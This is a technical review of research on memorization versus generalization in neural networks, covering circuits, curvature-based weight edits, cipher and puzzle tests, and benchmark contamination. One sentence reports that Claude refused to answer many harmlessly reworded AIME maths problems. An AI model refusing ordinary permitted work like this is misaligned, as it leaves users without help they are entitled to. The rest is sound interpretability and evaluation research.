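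They found a different circuit for each strategy. Counting what follows the current state uses an *induction head*, a pair of attention layers. The first layer gives each position information about the state before it. The second finds earlier positions that came just after the current state and reads the states there. If the current state is 4 and has been followed by 7 three times and by 2 once, the network gives 7 a higher probability than 2.

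The circuit that identifies a training chain also begins by pairing each state with the one before it. Its second attention layer then averages information about all the pairs into one list of numbers, the *task vector*, which the last MLP uses to look up the odds for that chain. Activation patching supports this account. When Gibson and colleagues moved the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted the next state using the first chain's odds.

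The circuits also help explain when each strategy appears. An induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network began memorizing first and never formed an induction head. With more, it formed the induction head first, though it could still memorize later. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting points, each network either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

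To test whether learning speed determines the outcome, they slowed the learning of the induction head's first step to a tenth of its normal rate. The boundary moved to about twice as many chains. This change doesn't affect the loss or program length of any predictor, so those two quantities can't fully explain which strategy the network uses. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula might still fit the slowed networks with different values of α, β and γ, since these depend on how a network learns.

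Gibson and colleagues also estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains, no amount of training would make their network switch to memorization. They attribute this mainly to the last MLP's limited ability to turn task vectors into the odds for so many chains. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from networks trained on fewer chains.

### When strategies share parts

Strategies and circuits don't match perfectly even in these small networks. With 64 and 128 chains, the circuit for identifying a chain reproduced the network's behavior well only when Gibson and colleagues added many more connections to it. Finding a task vector also doesn't show that a network is memorizing, because the same kind of circuit can generalize. A simplified network that could not form an induction head made accurate predictions for new chains when its task vector was large enough and it had trained on enough chains.

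Two strategies can even use the same attention heads. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on prompts with two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image to label. One of the labeled images always showed the same character as the third, and each character had the same label throughout training. The network first learned to find the matching image and copy its label. Later it relied on the labels it had learned during training.

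The second layer barely changed during this switch. When Singh and colleagues put its final version into networks saved earlier in training, all but those saved at the very beginning behaved much as before. When they froze the first layer during training, the network's behavior stopped changing. Halfway through the switch, the two strategies had equal influence on the output, but it would be wrong to assign half of the attention heads to each.

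*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transient generalization using models that learn only how to combine fixed internal features. If this explanation is right, a shift from generalizing to memorizing is not in itself evidence that two learned circuits are competing.

### Strategies left off the list

Relative distance can be misleading if the network uses a strategy that nobody has written down. In the two-color example, suppose a network only counts colors, but adds 2/7 to each count where G adds 1. After two red balls and a blue one, it gives red a probability of

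(2 + 2/7) / (3 + 4/7) = 0.64

This is exactly halfway between M's 0.68 and G's 0.60, so on this prompt the network scores 0.5, although it has stored nothing about any urn. The mistake shows up on a second prompt with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, where an even mixture of M and G would give 0.70 but the network gives 0.60. A good fit over many prompts is therefore evidence against a missing strategy only if that strategy would behave differently from the mixture on those prompts.

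Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from training tasks, and they name other sequences as a next step. Their formula's weight on M depends on the number of tasks and the length of training, but not on the prompt. A network could instead rely on M when the draws resemble a training urn and on G when they don't, which would be hard to detect using only sequences from training urns. Park and colleagues' success on new chains suggests that fixed weights were good enough for their networks, but it doesn't show that fixed weights would be good enough for other tasks.

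The handwriting experiment is a real example of a missing strategy. Earlier work contrasted copying a label from the prompt with recalling it from training. Both give the same answer on ordinary training prompts, so d(G, M) would be zero and relative distance undefined. Singh and colleagues therefore swapped the two labels in the prompt. By the end of training, the network gave the label it had learned for the character, which looks like pure recall.

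But when the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. When the label was present but attached to the wrong image, and the network had to choose between the two labels in the prompt, it was right 98.7% of the time. It was using what it had learned in training to select a label from the prompt, a hybrid that the researchers had not expected. A measure that included only copying and recall would have classified this network as relying on recall and wrongly predicted that it could name a character without seeing the label.

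## Removing little-shared weight directions to see which skills suffer

Nobody can write down predictors to compare with a language model on most of its tasks, such as answering trivia questions or solving word problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require knowing how the model does these tasks. They removed the parts of its weights that matter to few texts, then tested which skills suffered.

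### Why memorized examples look flat on average

A direction in weight space is a way of changing many weights together, such as raising one by 0.2 while lowering another by 0.1. Its *curvature* measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move that way. In a trained network, moving a distance x raises the loss by roughly

½ × curvature × x²

A small change to the relevant weights can make a network lose an example it has memorized, so the loss on that example has high curvature in some direction. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in image generators, using changes to the inputs instead of the weights. The loss curved more in two generators that had memorized 23% and 40% of their training images than in two that had memorized almost none.

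Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 examples, each in its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the others. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 2 each time, averages 2. The memorized examples therefore lie in the directions that are flatter on average.

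### Scoring the parts of a weight matrix

Computing all the curvatures exactly is impractical because it requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its table would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two smaller tables, one 4,000 × 4,000 and the other 10,000 × 10,000.

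They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix W, they recorded the activations going in, a, and the gradients at the output, g, which measure how much the loss would change if each output number changed slightly. They then computed two averages:

A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are uncorrelated patterns that together make up the incoming activations, and each one's eigenvalue, μ, is its average squared strength. The eigenvectors of G are patterns in the output, and each one's eigenvalue, λ, measures how strongly the loss depends on it. Each pair of an output pattern u and an input pattern v corresponds to one component of W, which detects v and produces u. The component's size is C = uᵀWv, and its curvature score is λ × μ. The score is high only if the input pattern is common or strong and the loss is sensitive to the output pattern.

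The edit keeps the highest-scoring pairs until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets the other components to zero. With two patterns on each side, the scores might be:

| | μ = 3 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 4 | 12 | 4 |
| λ = 1 | 3 | 1 |

The percentage kept is a share of the total curvature, not of the weights. The scores add up to 20, so keeping 60% requires a score of 12. One pair is enough to reach that, and the edit deletes the other three. Keeping 75% requires 15, which takes two pairs.

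The score also ignores how large each component is. By the formula above, deleting a component of size C raises the loss by about ½ × score × C². If C is 1 for the pair that scores 12 and 3 for the pair that scores 4, deleting the first raises the loss by about 6 and deleting the second raises it by about 18, but the edit keeps the first because its score is higher. The edit selects directions that many texts share, and these are not always the components whose deletion would raise the loss most.

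### Forgetting passages and wrong labels

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They changed two of the MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and kept 60% of the curvature. They then tested the edited model on passages from its training data that the unedited model could recite, meaning that it wrote the next 48 tokens exactly when given 64. They also tested whether the edited model could supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes.

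They compared the edit with two others. One uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to rank the components of a matrix by size alone. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The table also gives the *perplexity* on ordinary text, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

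| Model | Passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Size edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit stopped most recitation, including of quotes not used to design it. But the size edit worked about as well without using curvature, so this result is weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization. In a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, the curvature edit had a larger advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotes intact compared with 39.6% for the size edit.

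Exact recitation is an all-or-nothing test, so a modest loss of precision can look like almost total forgetting. A model with a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would complete all 48 tokens only about 3% of the time. The edited completions did differ from the originals in about 70% of their tokens, but one early mistake can change everything after it. The test can also fail without an edit. When Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, the Pythia models did not produce exact copies of 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

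The image experiment gives better evidence for curvature. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images, on ImageNet with 10% random labels. They then edited its first and last MLP layers, keeping 75% of the curvature:

| | Unedited | Size edit | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given for the same images | 10.5% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
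| New images classified correctly | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

Both edits removed most of the memorized labels, but the curvature edit recovered more of the true ones. The curvature edit also improved accuracy on new images, making up almost half of the gap to the 77.2% scored by the same kind of network trained without wrong labels. Like the modular addition networks trained on wrong labels, the network had learned much of the rule even though it had also memorized wrong answers.

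### Which skills the edit damages

The researchers then gave the edited language model a range of standard tests. "Open-book" questions come with a text that contains the answer, whereas the model has to answer "closed-book" questions from memory.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
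| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The trivia test TriviaQA allows a direct comparison because it can be given with or without a source text. The edit lowered the score from 78.0% to 64.8% without a source text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with one. It therefore damaged recall of facts more than the ability to understand and answer the questions.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep for the other two cities, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Not all its errors were this isolated, but other tests also suggest that the damage was specific to calculation. In one broad exam, the mathematics score fell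 from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the drop in arithmetic. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but the model still solved 61.0% of the GSM8K problems. Both edits lowered accuracy on one task, counting objects in a list, from 62.4% to 39.6% with the curvature edit and to 45.6% with BalancedSubnet, so this skill may be easy to disrupt in many ways.

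The evidence that logic improved is thin. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False", for which only the edited model gives the right answer, False. But the model makes two mistakes in getting there. It applies "or" before "and", which is the wrong order, and it evaluates "False or not (True)" as True when it is False.

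The shares in the table also don't correct for guessing. A model that had lost all its ability on the true-or-false test would still score about 50%, which is 65% of its original score. On GSM8K, where it has to write out a number, it would keep almost none of its score. Faithfulness scores avoid this problem by subtracting a baseline. The logic scores fell so little that the contrast with arithmetic still holds, but the exact differences between tasks aren't very informative.

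Among facts, accuracy fell most for rare ones. The researchers tested 26 kinds of relation, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy changed little for the most common kinds and fell by 78% for the least common. The researchers ranked the relations using measurements of how an earlier OLMo model represents each one, which tends to reflect how common it is. They did not count the facts in OLMo-2's training data.

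### Rarely used or narrowly useful

The edit shows how much a skill depends on directions with low average curvature. A direction can have low average curvature for several reasons, so a skill that keeps 66% of its score is not 34% memorization or 34% heuristics.

Arithmetic might depend on many narrow rules, each useful for only a few sums, or on a general algorithm that the sampled text seldom uses. Both would have low average curvature. For example, if one text in 1,000 contains a sum, and a mechanism shared by all sums has a curvature of 100 on those texts, its average curvature is 0.1, the same as for the memorized examples above.

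A general algorithm can also be easy to break because it has to be precise. If a model represents the numbers from 0 to 99 as evenly spaced points on a circle, neighboring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees gives the wrong number. By contrast, a small error in how a model processes a passage of text may not change its answer.

Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorized or narrow patterns, so their experiment doesn't settle the dispute about how language models add. In 2026, some of the same researchers contributed to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes the shared neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B as a general-purpose addition module.

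Computing the curvature on arithmetic problems alone could help distinguish these explanations. A mechanism used for most sums should then have high curvature, while a rule for answers between 150 and 180 should still have low curvature.

The choice of text also matters for model editing. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to find the flat directions, but writes new information into them rather than removing them, to avoid damaging the model's existing abilities. If those directions also support arithmetic and rare facts, such edits could harm both unless the text used to measure curvature contains enough examples of them.

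Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorized passages. After the edit, shifting the position of the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and further training might restore more. In its own summary, Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says it can be heavy-handed. The method also needs some known memorized passages, which the researchers used to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove.

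### Repeating the test with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the network preserved nearly all its accuracy on real images but gave less than 30% of the noise images their trained labels. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

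When 10% of the labels on real images were wrong, the edit separated true labels from memorized ones fairly well if curvature was measured only on correctly labeled images. It no longer separated them well when the measurement included mislabeled images and all the layers were edited together. Like Liu and Lu's way of dividing neurons, the edit therefore works best with a list of which labels are wrong.

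Bernstein and colleagues also checked which images contributed to each direction's curvature. Real images accounted for most of the curvature in the most curved directions, and noise images accounted for most of it in the flattest, as the averaging argument predicts. But mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed in the same proportion across all directions, even though the edit partly separated them in some layers. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain why the edit works on wrong labels.

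They also found the effect in transformers that had gone through transient generalization while learning to infer linear formulas from examples in the prompt. Keeping only the most curved directions in one MLP layer made the models worse on the training formulas but better on new ones, where they regained about half of the performance they had lost since their best point. The same edit to an attention layer only reduced performance.

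A simple linear model helps explain what else such an edit removes. Each example has r useful features and d random numbers that act as a barcode, identifying the example but containing no information about its true label. A model trained on n examples, some with wrong labels, uses the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterward reduces its squared error on new examples by

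noise variance × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 10 useful features, 400 barcode numbers and 1,000 examples, the reduction is 68% of the noise variance. With 10,000 examples it falls to 4%, because the model can't fit the errors as closely with the same 400 numbers.

In a real network, nobody knows which directions are barcodes. An edit that removes the directions with the least variance also removes useful features whose variance is below about

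1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 1,000 examples this is 1.64, although each barcode number has a variance of only 1. Even a useful feature that varies more than any single barcode number can therefore get lost among them. In this model, removing any directions does more harm than good when few labels are wrong, but removing some but not all of them works best when many are wrong. The loss of rare facts in OLMo-2 may be a similar side effect.

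Recitation also depends on parts of a model that the curvature edit doesn't change. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off attention heads that three language models didn't need on a standard test of text prediction. The models then recited 44% to 94% fewer passages. With 729 of its 1,200 heads switched off, GPT-2-XL recited 315 passages of 16 tokens, down from 5,590, and its perplexity on that test improved slightly. Switching off 729 heads at random reduced recitation even further but raised perplexity from 10 to 147. Since even random removal can greatly reduce recitation, a large fall means little without a check on what else the model has lost.

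### Following memorization through training

The curvature edit examines only a finished model. Eichin and colleagues studied how memorization develops, by splitting the effect of each training update on a passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the update points in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.1, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06. An alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.02, so three such updates would undo that improvement.

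They applied this to saved versions of the Pythia models, mainly the one with 1 billion parameters, and to 128 passages, half of them memorized and half controls. They didn't have the details of the original updates, so they simulated an update at each saved version. They call a memorized passage *recited* if it occurs more than five times in the training data and *recollected* otherwise.

When the simulated update included the passage itself, its average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other training data worked against recited passages for most of training, but had almost no effect on recollected ones on average. Some passages may need many repetitions because the model keeps partly forgetting them and has to relearn them, while a recollected passage lies in directions that other texts hardly change.

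The idea that memorization lies in little-shared directions therefore fits recollected passages better than recited ones. Yet many of Merullo and colleagues' printed examples are website boilerplate, which probably occurred many times in training. The two studies measured different models in different ways, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that one curvature score may not describe both kinds of memorization equally well.

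Much of the memorization happened early. The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on controls after 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Its performance on a test of basic grammar was leveling off at about the same time, so it memorized text while it was learning general patterns.

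At step 10,000, a simple classifier using the loss and the measurements of sensitivity, size and alignment could predict with 90.6% accuracy which passages the finished model would memorize. With the loss alone, it was 84.4% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

Eichin and colleagues also used these measurements to find the weights that contributed most to memorizing the passages. Setting at most 0.02% of the model's weights to zero stopped almost all recitation of those passages. They tested the edit on the same passages they had used to choose the weights, so the result doesn't show that it would stop recitation of other passages. Most of these weights were in attention layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues had edited late MLP layers. Recitation evidently depends on several parts of a model working together, so stopping it by damaging one part doesn't show that the memory is stored there.

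## Ciphers, logic puzzles and unit comparisons: estimates from answers alone

Researchers could edit OLMo-2 and ablate neurons in Llama because anyone can download those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can study only the models' answers. Even without ideal predictors like those for the urn task, the pattern of right and wrong answers can suggest how a model reached them.

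### What makes a cipher hard

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places decodes it. The same short procedure works for any shift and any word.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses this task because a common shift can still be hard to decode. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in internet text, where people use it to hide spoilers. It also takes the most steps to undo, because each letter must move 13 places in either direction, whereas a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward.

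They gave GPT-4 strings of seven letters and asked it to decode them one letter at a time before answering, a technique called *chain of thought*. They used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each string was. The most probable group contained common words such as "mariner", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each way of decoding should produce a different pattern:

| How the model decodes | Expected accuracy |
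|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 100% everywhere |
| Algorithm with random slips | Lower when each letter takes more steps |
| Memorization | Higher for common shifts |
| Preference for likely text | Higher for common words |

GPT-4 showed the last three patterns at once. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25, with a spike at 13. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the common words but only 26% of the nonsense.

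To test these effects together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a *logistic regression*, which predicts the probability p of a right answer from a weighted sum of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log(probability of the decoded string) + b₂ × frequency of the shift + b₃ × s + b₄ × min(s, 26 − s) + b₅ × log(probability of the coded string)

Here s is the shift, and min(s, 26 − s) is the number of steps in the shorter direction. The first four features each had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). This is strong evidence that the effects exist, but p-values don't measure their size, and with 12,500 problems even a weak effect can be highly significant. The regression therefore doesn't give the percentage of GPT-4's answers that came from memory.

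The written steps reveal more. GPT-4 sometimes decoded the letters wrongly and still gave the right word. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". The table shows the results for 100 strings of each kind:

| Letters → final answer | Shift 4, common words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, common words | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
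| Right → wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong → right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong → wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

At a shift of 4, GPT-4 repaired 46% of its faulty decodings of common words (34 of 74) but only 1% of its faulty decodings of nonsense. A preference for likely text would explain this difference. At a shift of 13, it repaired 65% for common words and 23% for nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for this common shift, GPT-4 also had a memorized way to get from the coded string to the answer.

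The spike at 13 may also occur because GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction, which does no harm at a shift of 13 because both directions lead to the same letter. But this should mainly improve the individual steps, and GPT-4 got all the letters right for only 16 of the common words at a shift of 13, compared with 26 at a shift of 4. Most of the advantage therefore seems to arise after the steps, although a string with one wrong letter is easier to repair than a string with several.

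Writing out the decoded letters still improved accuracy. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without a chain of thought, which was zero for most shifts.

The regression also assumes that the effects add up, and they may not. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o decode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. It decoded 100% of the English texts at the familiar shift of 3 and 68% at a shift of 9. It decoded 28% of the nonsense texts at a shift of 3 and 32% at a shift of 9, so the familiar shift didn't help with those. Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of particular words. In the GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, a familiar shift also helped with nonsense.

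### When a model makes too few mistakes

These scores are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least probable texts to 92% on the most probable. On the most probable texts, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12. It did better with 13, the more common shift, only on less probable texts, where it made more mistakes.

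*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested newer models on strings from the GPT-4 experiment, covering all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 98.4%, GPT-4o 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%. The test used only the most probable strings, so it doesn't show whether nonsense strings are still harder. o3-mini also made only 10 errors in 625 problems, too few for a regression to explain. Newer models can attack much harder ciphers. In a test described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical weaknesses.

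McCoy and colleagues used the length of o1's chain of thought to measure how hard a task was for it, which works even when accuracy is near 100%. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length in tokens. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right every time, and with second letters it was right 99.9% of the time. But it used far more tokens with second letters, so this rarer task was still harder for it.

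### Changing one statement in a puzzle

Another method is to change a problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". The only consistent answer is that Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the roles are reversed. A model that has memorized the first answer would get the second puzzle wrong.

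Their memorization score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved in both versions) / all puzzles

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If it solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those after the change, the score is (90 − 40) / 100 = 0.5. The score is a fraction of the puzzles, not of the model's neurons or stored information.

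A model can have a positive score without memorizing anything. Suppose it reasons unreliably and solves each puzzle with probability q, independently of the others. Its expected score is q × (1 − q), which is 0.24 if q is 0.6. The expected score of such a model can't exceed 0.25 as long as the changed puzzles are no harder than the originals.

Xie and colleagues further trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. On training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5, twice the maximum that unreliable reasoning alone could produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not seen.

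The models also got better at solving new puzzles as their memorization scores rose. This is possible because the score multiplies the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those it fails once they are changed, and the first can rise while the second falls. Suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails the changed versions of 80% of those, for a score of 0.32. Later it solves all of them and fails half of the changed versions, for a score of 0.5. The share of puzzles it solves in both versions has also risen, from 8% to 50%. Llama3-8B followed this pattern during training.

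Other tests confirmed that the models had learned something general. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only their final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so neither guessing nor a table of stored answers can explain the improvement.

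For a single puzzle, the score is 1 if the model fails on the changed version and 0 if it doesn't. Xie and colleagues tried to predict this score for three-person puzzles that Llama3-8B had solved. Given one puzzle with each score, a classifier using the text told them apart about 63% of the time and one using the model's activations did so 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could not test the activation-based classifier on GPT-4o-mini because that model's activations aren't public.

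### Fresh versions of competition problems

For more recent models, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the production of changed problems. A language model turns each problem into a template, with a program that chooses new values and another that computes the answer. They tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four sets of mathematics problems. Besides the school problems in GSM8K, they used two years of AIME, a difficult American competition, and Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but less widely used:

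| Problem set | Original problems | Fresh versions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% |

Accuracy fell clearly only on the problems that were both hard and widely available, and it fell twice as far on the older competition. If rewriting made problems harder in general, accuracy should have fallen on Beyond-AIME too. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with particular problems.

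The 14-point fall on AIME 2024 is a net figure, so it understates how many problems models solved only in the original version if they also solved some only in the fresh version. It also doesn't mean that 14% of the answers were memorized. In two examples that Cheng and colleagues examined, a model reused part of the original solution where it no longer applied. One model stopped checking cases after the fourth, where the original problem required it to stop. Here, this counts as a heuristic that works for one version of the problem, not as recall of the answer.

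Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and all 16 models received the same fresh versions. If a few of those versions were unusually hard, every model's score would fall, and testing more models wouldn't reveal the cause. The competition's problem writers may also have chosen numbers that make a problem work out neatly. Results were similar when two other language models produced new versions of the same problems, so a few unusually hard versions are an unlikely explanation, but the neat numbers could still have an effect. Cheng and colleagues propose repeating the test with problems published after all the models' training ended. Familiarity should have no effect on those problems, so any fall in scores would have another cause.

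### Other reasons for failing a changed problem

A model can fail a changed problem without having memorized the original. Xie and colleagues reversed the roles in their puzzles so that knights always lie. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score rose to about 0.8. They suspect the models kept treating knights as truthful because the word "knight" usually has good associations. If so, the score would count a strong assumption about one word as memorization of hundreds of puzzles.

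The format of a prompt can also cause failures. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Most leading models performed well, but Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, partly because the altered text broke up into unusual tokens. Neither refusals nor token problems are evidence of memorization.

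*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory should repeat the old answer when a problem's meaning changes, and may fail when only the wording changes. Xie and colleagues found higher memorization scores after changing a puzzle's logic than after most changes to its wording, so their models could often handle a reworded puzzle. But solving a reworded puzzle doesn't prove that a model reasons, because it might recognize the puzzle and recall the answer.

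A model's wrong answer is more informative than the fact that it failed. If the model gives the original puzzle's answer to a changed version, it is probably recalling that answer. *MemoReason* (2026) paired questions about factual documents with questions about invented ones that required the same reasoning. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented documents, but the wrong answers were rarely facts from the factual documents. Familiar material evidently helped the models in some way other than supplying the answer.

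### Matching a model's next word

Researchers can also write down simple rules and count how often a model's output matches them. Nguyen (2024) tried this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, using transformers that predict the next token of children's stories or Wikipedia articles. An *n-gram* rule looks up a short sequence of tokens in the training data and predicts the token that most often followed it. Nguyen's rules could also ignore some of the preceding tokens or let any token replace them. For example, given "Roxy loved to", one rule looks up every sequence made of any token followed by "loved to". Both this rule and the model predict "play".

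With rules covering up to seven tokens, the best rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. This method needs the training data but not the model's weights.

Nguyen got the 79% by comparing each prediction with 378 rules and keeping the one whose probabilities were closest to the model's. Choosing a rule after seeing the prediction makes a match more likely, so the 79% doesn't measure how often the model used n-gram rules. If ten independent rules each matched a model 20% of the time, at least one would match 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A single rule chosen in advance, which uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data, matched the story model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

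Even a rule chosen in advance can match the answers of a model that doesn't use it. A rule that is right on 95% of inputs will agree that often with a model that uses an exact algorithm, and a random sample of 100 inputs would contain only about five on which they differ. It is better to choose such inputs deliberately.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, did this with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". An exact method converts both quantities to the same unit. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the quantities is

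margin = log(r₁) − log(r₂) + log(s₁) − log(s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is about −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger. A model could instead use two simple cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. An invented example gives the number cue a weight of 2 and the unit cue a weight of 3, with positive totals favoring the first quantity:

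| Comparison | Number cue | Unit cue | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km or 3 m | +2 | +3 | +5 | 5 km (right) |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +2 | −3 | −1 | 1.2 m (right) |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | +2 | −3 | −1 | 1.2 m (wrong) |

The cues are the same for 110 cm and 130 cm, so the heuristic gives the same answer for both, even though the right answer changes. Only the third comparison can distinguish it from exact conversion.

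The real models did well when the two quantities were far apart and much worse when they were nearly equal. To see what determined their choices, Sasaki and colleagues built *surrogate models*, simple formulas that predict a language model's output from chosen features. The target was the language model's preference, measured as the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two possible answers. The table shows the share of variance in this preference that each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, on metric lengths:

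| Features in the formula | All comparisons | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which number and which unit are larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Exact margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |

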